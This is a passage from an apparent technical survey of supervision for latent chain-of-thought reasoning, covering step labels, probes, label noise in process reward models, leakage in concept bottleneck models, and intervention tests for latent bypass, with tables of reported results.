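The training sets differ between rows, and the last row also uses different test problems, so comparisons are best made within a row. On equations, the best latent method scores 8 points below written steps. On MATH, every latent method loses more than half of the accuracy of written steps. Most of the evidence for latent step labels comes from data like the first row's, bare equations from GSM8K-Aug, so it is weak evidence about the long solutions that reasoning models now produce. Yerram and colleagues did not train LOTUS in this comparison, and they tested only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

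### What the conversions assume

SIM-CoT assumes that one latent step is the right size for one written step, but there is some evidence against this. Chen and colleagues got 4.2 points more from two latent steps than from one. In CODI, where the model can arrange its latent steps freely, Shen and colleagues found that intermediate results alternate with latent steps that decode to nothing meaningful. They suggest that the model may need an extra round of computation for each result. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* interprets a similar alternating pattern as a sign of collapse, because the states at odd positions become nearly identical to one another, as do those at even positions. None of these experiments settles which interpretation is right.

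LOTUS offers more dramatic but ambiguous evidence. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 49.7% when each block had one position instead of 25. But LOTUS cuts each step to fit its block, so with one position the label is only the step's first token. The drop could come from the lost label as much as from the lack of space.

*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* replaces the one-to-one match with a softer one. It learns a set of reference vectors, describes every latent step and every written token by its similarity to them, and matches those with similar descriptions. One latent step can then share several tokens' labels, and one token can label several latent steps. Early in training, a penalty keeps the match roughly in order:

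$$\text{penalty} = \alpha\,(u-v)^2$$

Here $u$ is the relative position of the token and $v$ that of the latent step, each running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and $\alpha$ falls to zero by the end of training. On grade-school problems, this approach beat SIM-CoT by 4.6 points with a small Qwen model, 2.3 with GPT-2 and 0.5 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Another assumption is that the number of steps can be fixed in advance. Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K solutions, but harder problems vary more. Adding latent steps doesn't solve this by itself. On the model-written solutions, CODI scored 25.5% with 6 latent steps, 28.4% with 10 and 27.5% with 20. Dividing a long solution among a few latent steps also requires choosing where to cut it. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a method for questions about images, gives each latent step an equal share of the tokens,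 so a cut can fall in the middle of an inference.

Labels also fix the order of the steps, which penalises a solver that doubles before it subtracts. LOTUS has a further problem because each position predicts its token independently. If some training solutions begin the second step with "12 − 5" and others with "12 × 2", the loss is lowest when each position splits its probability between the two, which also allows "12 × 5". Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss resolves the conflict, since the answer depends on all the positions together. As evidence, they found that removing either loss made the correct written solution less likely under the model's readout.

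Training data can make a fixed order of steps look more natural than it is. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the problems in GSM8K-Aug fall into only 100 structures. When they held out some three-step structures from training, CODI solved 27.1% of the problems with those structures and C-MTP solved 42.9%. CODI had apparently learned particular sequences of operations more than a general way of combining operations.

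Finally, a loss on the text of a step trains the latent step to encode the wording as well as the result. If the label is "She gives away 5, so 12 − 5 = 7 are left", the latent step has to help the decoder predict "gives away" as well as the 7. This may be why SIM-CoT, which was slightly ahead of CODI when the steps were equations, was 3.5 points behind when they were sentences. CODI isn't trained to reproduce the words, so it can discard them. Yet LOTUS also trains on every word and, at 3 billion parameters, reached 68.1% with sentence-length steps, about the same as written steps (68.4%). It has up to 25 positions for each step, so the wording leaves more room for the result.

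### Reading a step back out

To compare how much of the written steps different methods preserve, Chen and colleagues built the *Unified Latent Probe*. They froze the trained models, recorded their latent steps and trained one new decoder on the recordings from all of them. The probe gets a latent step $L_t$ and tries to write the corresponding text $S_t$. Its average loss can't be lower than $H(S_t \mid L_t)$, the uncertainty about the text that remains once the latent step is known, so it gives a lower bound on the information they share:

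$$I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid L_t) \;\geq\; H(S_t) - \text{probe loss}$$

A lower loss therefore means that the probe recovered more of the step. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of decoder and got the same ranking. These are the losses per token for one of them, a small transformer:

| Training | Accuracy | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 18.3% | 0.824 |
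| Answer only, with decoder | 18.2% | 0.775 |
| Answer only, with fixed vector | 13.1% | 1.049 |
| Staged | 31.2% | 0.722 |
| Staged, with decoder | 34.9–39.1% | 0.375 |
| Staged, with fixed vector | 23.2% | 1.097 |

A loss of 0.375 means that the probe typically gave the correct token a probability of about 69%, compared with 44% at 0.824. The most accurate method also has the latent steps that are easiest to read, and Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is strictly limited by the information in those steps. Their results don't fully support this, because staged training with a fixed vector has the worst probe loss but is more accurate than all three methods that train on the answer without stages. According to the paper's appendix, the models had the earlier correct steps in their context when the latent steps were recorded, which probably made the text easier to recover than it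 would be in normal use.

More importantly, a step that the probe can read may have no influence on the answer. Adding a decoder to answer-only training lowered the probe loss slightly but did not change accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the answer loss still acted mainly on the first latent step, and concluded that the model stored text for the decoder while getting its answer by another route. The small difference in probe loss is only modest evidence for this, but nothing in the training loss prevents it. To rule it out, researchers have to intervene on the latent steps and see whether the answer changes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines this kind of causal question in Coconut and CODI.

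## How wrong or incomplete labels change what a model represents

Training treats every label as correct, so a model can fit faulty labels well and end up representing something other than the steps they are meant to describe. What it represents depends on whether the errors are random or systematic, and on what the labels leave out.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeller flips each yes-or-no label with probability $e$, whatever the step. Let $p$ be the probability that a step of a given kind is correct. The label is 1 if the step is correct and the labeller leaves the label alone, or if the step is wrong and the labeller flips it. The expected label is therefore

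$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With enough data, a PRM that minimises cross-entropy outputs this average. As long as $e$ is below 50%, the average rises with $p$, so the PRM still ranks steps in the right order. A threshold of 0.5 also still separates steps that are probably correct from steps that are probably wrong. But the scores move closer together. Take one kind of step that is correct 95% of the time and another that is correct 5% of the time:

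| Flip rate | Mostly correct steps | Mostly wrong steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

At a flip rate of 40%, the gap between the two averages is a fifth of its original size. The PRM could still learn the exact averages from unlimited data, but with limited data, the smaller gap alone means it needs 25 times as many labels to tell them apart. The variance of the labels is also about five times as high, which brings the total to roughly 130 times as many.

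### Flipped concept labels

Concept bottleneck models are a good place to test this, because their answers are supposed to depend only on the labelled steps. A concept predictor estimates how likely each concept is, and an answer predictor sees only those estimates. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: the answer predictor learns from the labelled concepts.
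- Sequential: the answer predictor learns from the outputs of a finished concept predictor.
- Joint: both parts learn together, from a weighted sum of the concept loss and the answer loss.

With clean labels for the CUB bird photographs, these versions misidentified 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% of the test birds. An ordinary network without concepts misidentified 17.5%.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label with a fixed probability and trained the two parts independently. They used CUB, with 112 concepts and 200 species, and AwA2, which has 85 concepts and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The fourth column shows how often the answer predictor named the right species when it received the true value of every concept:

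| Labels flipped | CUB concepts | CUB species | CUB species, true concepts | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

The concept predictor averaged out much of the noise, as the formula suggests. With 40% of its training labels flipped to the wrong value, it still got 85.4% of the concepts right on test photographs. But the whole model identified only 4.0% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

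One reason is that each bird has so many concepts that an error rate of 3.5% means about 4 wrong ones, and 14.6% means about 16. Similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily make one look like another. AwA2 was probably affected less because its 50 kinds of animal are easier to tell apart than 200 species of bird.

The errors were also concentrated in the concepts that most influenced the model's answers. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if noise lowered its accuracy by more than average, which was true of about 23% of concepts. At 40% noise, the model got 39.6% of the susceptible concepts right, compared with 98.6% of the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible. Similar concepts were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips, so the pattern was not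 due to chance.

An accuracy of 39.6% is worse than guessing, so the model's errors can't have been purely random. A likely reason is that informative concepts tend to be rare. Suppose 5% of birds have blue wings. With 40% of the labels flipped, 41% of the photographs are labeled "blue wings", and only 7% of those labels are right. A model that hasn't learned to recognize blue wings does best by giving every bird a probability of 0.41, which counts as "no". This is correct for most birds but wrong for all those with blue wings, the birds that the concept would help to identify. Random label errors can therefore produce systematic errors in the model. Park and colleagues also suggest rarity as a cause, along with ambiguous concepts.

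Noise damaged the answer predictor too. Even with every concept corrected, the model trained at 40% noise identified only 53.1% of the birds, fewer than the clean model identified with no corrections. Its answer predictor had learned from about 30 photographs per species, each with about 45 wrong concept labels. For Le Conte's sparrow, the most important concepts kept mostly the same order at 20% noise. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no influence, "orange upper tail" counted as evidence against the species, and irrelevant concepts had gained large weights.

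Flipping the species labels did far less harm than flipping the concept labels. Park and colleagues think this is because the answer predictor is a single linear layer, which is too simple to memorise many wrong labels. A more basic reason may be that a flipped species label can become any of 199 other species, so at 40% noise the true species still has 60% of the labels and each of the others has about 0.2%. A flipped yes-or-no concept label can only become the opposite answer, so the split is 60% to 40%. Most verdicts on reasoning steps are also yes-or-no labels.

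The researchers tried two remedies. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks, at each training update, for the small change in the weights that would raise the loss most, and computes the update from there. This favours solutions that don't depend on exact weights. The other remedy is to have a person correct some of the concepts at test time, starting with those whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. These are the shares of birds identified, in per cent:

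| Training and choice of concepts | 20% noise, no corrections | 20% noise, ten corrections | 40% noise, no corrections | 40% noise, ten corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random concepts | 50.3 | 62.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary, most uncertain concepts | 50.3 | 82.0 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| SAM, most uncertain concepts | 54.2 | 85.1 | 5.0 | 12.4 |

At 20% noise, ten well-chosen corrections raised accuracy above the clean model's 74.3%, though someone has to look at each photograph to make them. At 40% noise, nothing helped much. SAM itself added 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 at 20% noise and 1.0 at 40%, so its benefit was modest and not specific to noise.

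### Noise in the training of PRMs

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy labels in PRMs for problems that include images. The training set has 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million steps, and a step counts as correct if any of 16 rollouts reaches the right answer. The amount of data made little difference. A PRM trained on a random 5% of the solutions had an F1 of 63.3 on human-labelled test steps, compared with 65.1 for one trained on all of them.

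Li and colleagues explain this plateau by what noise does to individual training updates. When a PRM gives a step the score $q$ and the label is $y$, the correction is proportional to $q - y$. Suppose $q$ is already the true probability that the step is correct. With correct labels, the average squared size of the correction is then $q(1-q)$, apart from a factor that depends on the hidden state. With flipped labels it is $1 - 3q(1-q)$. If the labeller flips a share $e$ of the labels, the overall average is

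$$(1-e)\,q(1-q) + e\,\big[1-3q(1-q)\big] = (1-4e)\,q(1-q) + e$$

For a step that is correct 99% of the time, the average squared correction is about 0.01 with clean labels, so the step barely affects training. If 10% of labels are flipped, the average rises to about 0.11. For a step that is equally likely to be right or wrong, it is 0.25 with or without these flips. Label noise therefore produces large corrections on steps that the PRM already judges well, and these obscure some of the useful corrections. At a flip rate of 25%, the average squared correction is the same for every step.

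The size of a correction is only a rough guide to how much a PRM learns from it. The plateau could also come from biased labels, since adding more of them would only repeat the same mistakes. Human annotators marked 29% of the test steps as incorrect, while the rollout method marked only 3.6% of the training steps that way. The test and training solutions come from different models, but a gap this large suggests that many wrong training steps were labeled correct.

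Li and colleagues then looked for the most useful solutions. They scored each solution by

$$\big(m(1-m) + 0.05\big)\times R$$

where $m$ is the share of its steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average rollout success rate of those steps. Consider three solutions with four steps each:

| Successful rollouts out of 16, step by step | $m$ | $R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 14, 12, 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.203 |
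| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.020 |

The first solution scores highest because it contains a clear error after steps that are probably sound. The last has the same hard labels, but its three steps labeled correct nearly always led to failure, so some of those labels are probably false positives.

With one base model, the top 10% of solutions by this score gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly more than the whole dataset. With the other, it took the top 25% to match the whole dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from the greater number of wrong steps. Among subsets with 25% of the data, random selection scored 63.4, choosing solutions with both kinds of label scored 64.7, and the full formula scored 65.5. Choosing by $R$ alone scored 62.8, less than random selection. This is modest evidence that avoiding unreliable labels helps, and only when the subset also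 has a good mix of labels.

Li and colleagues also tried relabelling steps with very few successful rollouts as wrong. As in the Qwen team's tests with eight rollouts, stricter thresholds made the results worse. F1 fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when a step needed more than one success to count as correct, and to 63.0 when it needed more than two.

### Errors that lean one way

When labels are flipped at random less than 50% of the time, the expected label of a wrong step stays below 0.5, but biased errors can push it above 0.5. Suppose wrong steps of one kind are labelled "correct" 57% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds when the completer repairs the mistake one time in ten. A PRM that can recognise this kind of step minimises its loss by scoring it 0.57, so it approves every such step at the usual threshold of 0.5.

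More data makes this worse. A learner that follows the majority of 11 such labels will wrongly approve the step 68% of the time. With 101 labels the error rate rises to about 92%, and with 1,001 the learner is virtually always wrong. A small sample sometimes gives the right verdict by chance, but this becomes less likely as the number of labels grows.

Bias can also reverse the ranking of steps, which random flips can't do. If a problem is so hard that the completer solves it from a correct step only one time in 20, that step gets the label "correct" 34% of the time, so an ideal learner scores it at 0.34. The learner scores the wrong step above at 0.57, so any threshold that accepts the correct step also accepts the wrong one.

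Consistent labeling errors can also distort a model's intermediate steps while doing little harm to its answers. In an appendix experiment, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the concepts for each bird species, and its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. (Random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time, so the researchers probably used a stricter measure of overlap.) A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels and 57.7% for one trained on human labels with 10% flipped at random.

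ChatGPT labelled species instead of individual photographs, so every photograph of a crow had the same labels, right or wrong. If ChatGPT labelled crows as having white wings, the concept predictor could learn to output "white wings" for anything that looked like a crow, and the answer predictor could learn that this output suggests a crow. The answer would be right, but the "white wings" output would indicate that the bird looked like a crow, not that its wings were white. Anyone who judged these labels by the model's final accuracy would conclude that they were nearly as good as human ones.

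A PRM can similarly drift from judging steps to predicting whether the answer is right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a sign of this drift. For four PRMs, including the Math-Shepherd one, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the last step, which normally just states the answer. The lowest score largely decides whether a solution wins best-of-N selection when solutions are ranked by the product or minimum of their step scores.

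Some of these low scores are legitimate. If a PRM scores the whole solution so far, the last score reflects every earlier mistake and should often be the lowest. But the team's own PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered labels, gave the last step their lowest score much less often.

The Qwen team attributes the drift to developers who optimise PRMs for best-of-N, which checks only final answers. The labels probably contribute too. Once a solution has stated its answer, a completer has nothing to add, so the rollout label for the last step is the outcome label, with no sampling error. Labels for earlier steps are much noisier. A PRM trained on this mixture can reduce its loss most reliably by learning to recognise wrong answers. The mixture can't explain all four cases, because two of the PRMs derived their step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels.

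If PRMs have become outcome models in practice, a real outcome model should do about as well at finding errors. The Qwen team tested a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model on ProcessBench by giving it each partial solution as if it were complete. It scored 38.9, compared with 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM. The comparison isn't fair because the outcome model was about ten times as large, but it shows that a PRM's step labels may add less than expected.

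### Information that the labels leave out

Correct labels can still omit information that the answer depends on. A model can then encode the missing information in the exact values of its predictions for the labeled concepts. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts are no help. But suppose the concept predictor gives these probabilities:

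| Photograph | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The answer predictor can now output "cat" whenever the score for fur is higher than the score for tail. Concept accuracy does not reveal this, because it is 100% at a threshold of 0.5.

Joint training strongly favours this code. If the model assigned both concepts a probability of 0.95 for every animal, its concept loss would be about 0.103 per photograph and its answer loss would be 0.693, the same as guessing by coin toss. With the code, the concept loss rises to 0.113, but the answer loss falls to 0.051 if the answer predictor gives the right animal a probability of 0.95. With equal weights, the total loss falls from 0.796 to 0.164.

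The code can break when a person corrects a concept. Suppose someone sees that a dog has fur and sets that concept to 1. The correction is accurate, but it erases the information the model was using. Fur now scores higher than tail, so the model answers "cat".

Leakage can occur even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept predictor to predict whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained an answer predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two outputs. Since the correct concept values were always "no", accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The outputs were close to zero but varied slightly with the shape of the digit.

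Another of their experiments tests what happens when one label is missing. Three independent numbers can each be positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The concepts are the three signs, but the model gets labels for only two. These two signs settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third. A model that used only these two signs would therefore have to guess in half the cases. It would score a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and a network given the two true signs did exactly that. The jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 99.9%, and either of its two concept outputs could predict the missing sign well above chance.

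Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a spare, unlabelled output, hoping it would encode the missing sign. The spare output did so only in some training runs, and the labelled outputs still carried extra information. Forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in a medical task. Their models graded the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, normally by way of ten concepts such as bone spurs. The researchers trained models with only one of the ten and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. These are typical errors in the grade (root mean square), where lower is better:

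| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 8 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single concept, the joint model did nearly as well as it did with all ten. It also far outperformed the predictor given the concept's true values, so its one output must have carried much more than the concept. The sequential and independent models performed close to that predictor, although the sequential one did slightly better on each of these concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only safe option. Independent training fits the answer predictor to true concept values, so the predictor never learns to use extra information encoded in the decimals.

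They also checked which parts of a bird photograph affect each concept. The output for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They warn that the method for finding relevant pixels may be unreliable, but the labels could also explain this result. Every bird of a species has the same labels in CUB, so a model can predict the wing pattern from the beak.

In Park and colleagues' appendix, joint training still identified 50.1% of the birds at 40% noise on CUB, compared with 4.0% for independent training, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. Leakage probably explains this result, since the answer loss had apparently turned the concept outputs into whatever helped to identify the species. The concept accuracies may be unreliable, however, because they stay close to 100% minus the flip rate at every noise level, which is also what a good model would score if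 the test labels had flips in them. Independent training best preserves the meaning of the concepts but loses the most accuracy when the labels are noisy.

### Preventing and measuring leakage

Passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents the code but makes the model less accurate. A cat and a dog then both arrive as "fur: yes, tail: yes", and the model has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about an image, so this is only a partial solution. Each concept shows which side of some boundary the image lies on, and enough of them locate it fairly precisely.

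Havasi and colleagues instead try to remove the reason for leakage. They add a *side channel*, a few unlabelled yes-or-no outputs that learn information missing from the labelled concepts that helps predict the answer. They also predict the concepts one after another, so the model can learn relationships between them, such as that animals with scales don't have fur. In their experiments, the side channel made models with yes-or-no concepts more accurate without making the concept predictions worse.

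They measure how complete a set of concepts is by the share of the useful information it contains:

$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable tells us about another), $y$ is the answer, $c$ is the concepts and $x$ is the input. For cats and dogs with only fur and tail, $C$ is 0. In the example with three signs, two of them determine the answer half the time and otherwise reveal nothing about it, so $C$ is 0.5. A low value suggests that the labels need additions.

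Whether a side channel removes leakage or only moves it depends on how leakage is defined. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a direct route for leakage. A side channel at least puts the extra information in a known place, so researchers can switch the channel off and measure how much accuracy depends on it.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between *sufficient* and *minimal* representations, which helps explain why leakage is so common. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. An ordinary concept loss rewards only sufficiency, and so do losses for latent steps. If a decoder has to recover "12 − 5 = 7" from a hidden state, the loss penalises a missing 7 but not extra information in the state. A single number was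 enough to carry extra information about a knee x-ray, and a hidden state in GPT-2 contains 768 numbers.

Researchers have since developed several ways to measure leakage. One compares how much a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the answer with how much its true value $c_i$ does:

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$$

In the cat and dog example, neither true concept gives any information about which animal it is. If the model predicts exactly 0.95 for fur on every cat and 0.94 on every dog, the predicted value alone identifies the animal, so the difference in information is one full bit. This difference is harder to estimate from data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a similar measure on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended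 on which classifier they used for the estimates.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score based on accuracy. The paper ranks the concepts from least to most relevant to the answer, then adds them one at a time and measures how much better the predicted concepts are than the true ones at predicting the answer. Irrelevant concepts should not help predict the answer, so any advantage their predicted values have over the true ones is suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether a person is male stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

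A blunter test is to retrain the model with each image's concept labels swapped for those of another image. The labels then contain no information about the image, so a model that relies on them should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) used this test. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts scored near chance. An earlier model, LF-CBM, which passes on continuous values, remained almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy hardly depended on correct concept labels.

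A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of model, meaning how much more information about the answer their predicted concepts carry than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. CEM and ProbCBM, two newer designs that represent concepts more richly, leaked about twice as much, at 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

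## Hidden steps that match the labels without affecting the answer

A language model can answer without using its latent steps, much as ECBM predicts without using its concepts, because it still has access to the question when it answers. In the apple problem, a decoder might recover 12 and 7 from the latent steps while the model computes 14 directly from the question. *Latent bypass* occurs when the latent steps have little or no effect on the model's answer. Detecting it requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the latent steps and check whether the answer changes.

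### What each intervention can show

| Change to the latent steps | What unchanged accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| Remove them all | The model needs neither their content nor the extra computation |
| Stop after the first few | The model needs none of the later ones |
| Replace them with noise, zeros or a fixed vector | The model doesn't need their content |
| Replace them with another problem's latent steps | The same, using states of a familiar kind |
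| Supply oracle latents | Better latent steps would not help this model |

If accuracy falls, the reason is often unclear. The model may have lost information it was using, or the replacement may be so unlike anything in training that it disrupts the model in other ways. The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal states outside their natural range.

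In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Monet, a model that answers questions about pictures, on GQA, a set of questions that need several steps. It scored 70.2% with its own latent steps and 69.8% with latent steps made from an unrelated picture, so their content hardly mattered. The score fell to 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent steps. On their own, these drops could be misread as evidence that the content matters a great deal.

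RoT, a model trained to make its latent steps match images of written solutions, behaves similarly. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, found that its accuracy fell from 43% to 1% when they deleted or randomised the latent steps, but only to 42% when they replaced them with steps from another problem. RoT needs something like its usual latent steps in those positions, but they can come from a different problem with little loss of accuracy.

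Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a chess model with latent steps until 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing the steps with a fixed vector or with noise of matching size made no detectable difference, and removing them hurt performance slightly. Replacing them with exact zeros cut the share of legal moves to 9%. Testing only zeros would have made the model seem to depend heavily on its latent steps.

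Unchanged accuracy is therefore more informative than a drop. Viveiros and colleagues point out that if the model does as well with even one uninformative replacement, the original latent steps weren't necessary for that accuracy. The steps may still have influenced the answer when they were present, because a network may have several ways to reach the same answer and switch to another when one fails. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists this effect among the complications of interventions.

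### Logic puzzles and arithmetic

Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent steps in four methods (Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR). On the ProsQA logic puzzles, which have two possible answers, every method except CoLaR was about as accurate with no latent steps as with the full number. CoLaR's accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the same as guessing.

On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy generally rose with the number of latent steps. CODI with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 55.6% of problems, and it still solved about 30% with no latent steps. The same Llama model solves about as many when trained to answer directly, so the 30% may reflect ordinary ability more than a special shortcut.

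Cui and colleagues also added noise to the latent steps just before the answer. For comparison, they added it to the last token before the answer in a model that writes its steps out. These are the results with Llama, in per cent:

| Method | Arithmetic | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
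| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written steps | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

The best comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, because this version of SIM-CoT is CODI with a step label for each latent step. The two are equally accurate without noise, but SIM-CoT loses much more accuracy when noise is added. This supports Cui and colleagues' conclusion that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, but the support is limited. With GPT-2, CODI scored 8.9% under noise and SIM-CoT scored 7.1%, and on ProsQA the step labels made little difference with either model.

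The noise was also more than 100 times as large as a typical latent step. With it, the written-step model scored only 0.4% on ProsQA. A model that lost its reasoning but could still choose between the two answers would get about half right, so the noise must have disrupted the output itself. It may have done the same on arithmetic. This concern doesn't apply to the ProsQA results for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, because their accuracy barely changed.

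Cui and colleagues argue that stronger supervision has a cost, which is that a latent step can keep fewer alternatives open. To measure this, they sampled 100 answers to each arithmetic problem after the latent steps and counted how many different ones appeared:

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, improved version | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | 3.2 | 7.6 |

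The evidence for this trade-off comes mainly from CoLaR with GPT-2. SIM-CoT produced slightly more alternatives than CODI with both models, the opposite of what the argument implies.

Having more alternatives may not help much. When the improved Coconut did one step in latent form and wrote out the rest, at least one of 100 samples was correct on 82.3% of problems, compared with 62.2% when it wrote out every step. But the most frequent answer was correct about 44% of the time in both cases. The number of alternatives shrank as the model took more latent steps, whereas it would grow in a search that kept every path open.

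### Is the benefit in the training?

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped Coconut and CODI early and checked whether the models' answers matched the ones they gave after all six latent steps. On ProsQA and another logic dataset, PrOntoQA, the models rarely needed any latent steps to give the same answer. Models with written steps needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, the latent models needed some of their steps.

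But a model trained only with latent steps has no training in answering without them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models to answer in three ways: directly, after latent steps or after written steps. On the logic datasets, the direct and latent modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On arithmetic, the latent mode was 5.9 points better than the direct mode for CODI with GPT-2, but for the other three models it ranged from 0.9 points better to 2.4 points worse.

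For comparison, a separately trained Llama-based CODI model scored 56.0%, and a model trained only to answer directly scored 30.1%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the advantage of latent models on the logic datasets probably comes from their training rather than from the extra computation when they answer. Training could also explain much of the gap in arithmetic.

The conclusion may not extend to arithmetic. When trained separately with Llama, CODI was 3.4 points behind written steps, but in the three-way model it was 19.9 points behind. Training all three modes together may have weakened the latent one, in which case the comparison understates how useful latent steps can be.

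Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They exchanged the reasoning steps of different questions, in either latent or written form:

| Model | Latent steps | After exchange | Written steps | After exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% | 40.6% | 75.2% | 25.3% |
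| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 69.9% | 75.2% | 37.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 23.7% |

The latent steps had little effect on accuracy, but exchanging them changed between 8% and 23% of answers, compared with 53% to 75% for written steps. The models had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA and had no practice using it for general knowledge, so the result may not hold for questions like those in training.

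Zhang and colleagues also trained Coconut on questions with a passage that hinted at the answer. The model then scored nearly 100% when the hint favoured the right answer, 13% without a hint and almost 0% when the hint favoured a wrong answer. A model trained without hints scored slightly above 60% in all three cases. This shows that latent reasoning doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not that it causes them, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on the same hints with written steps throughout.

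### Readable steps that the answer ignores

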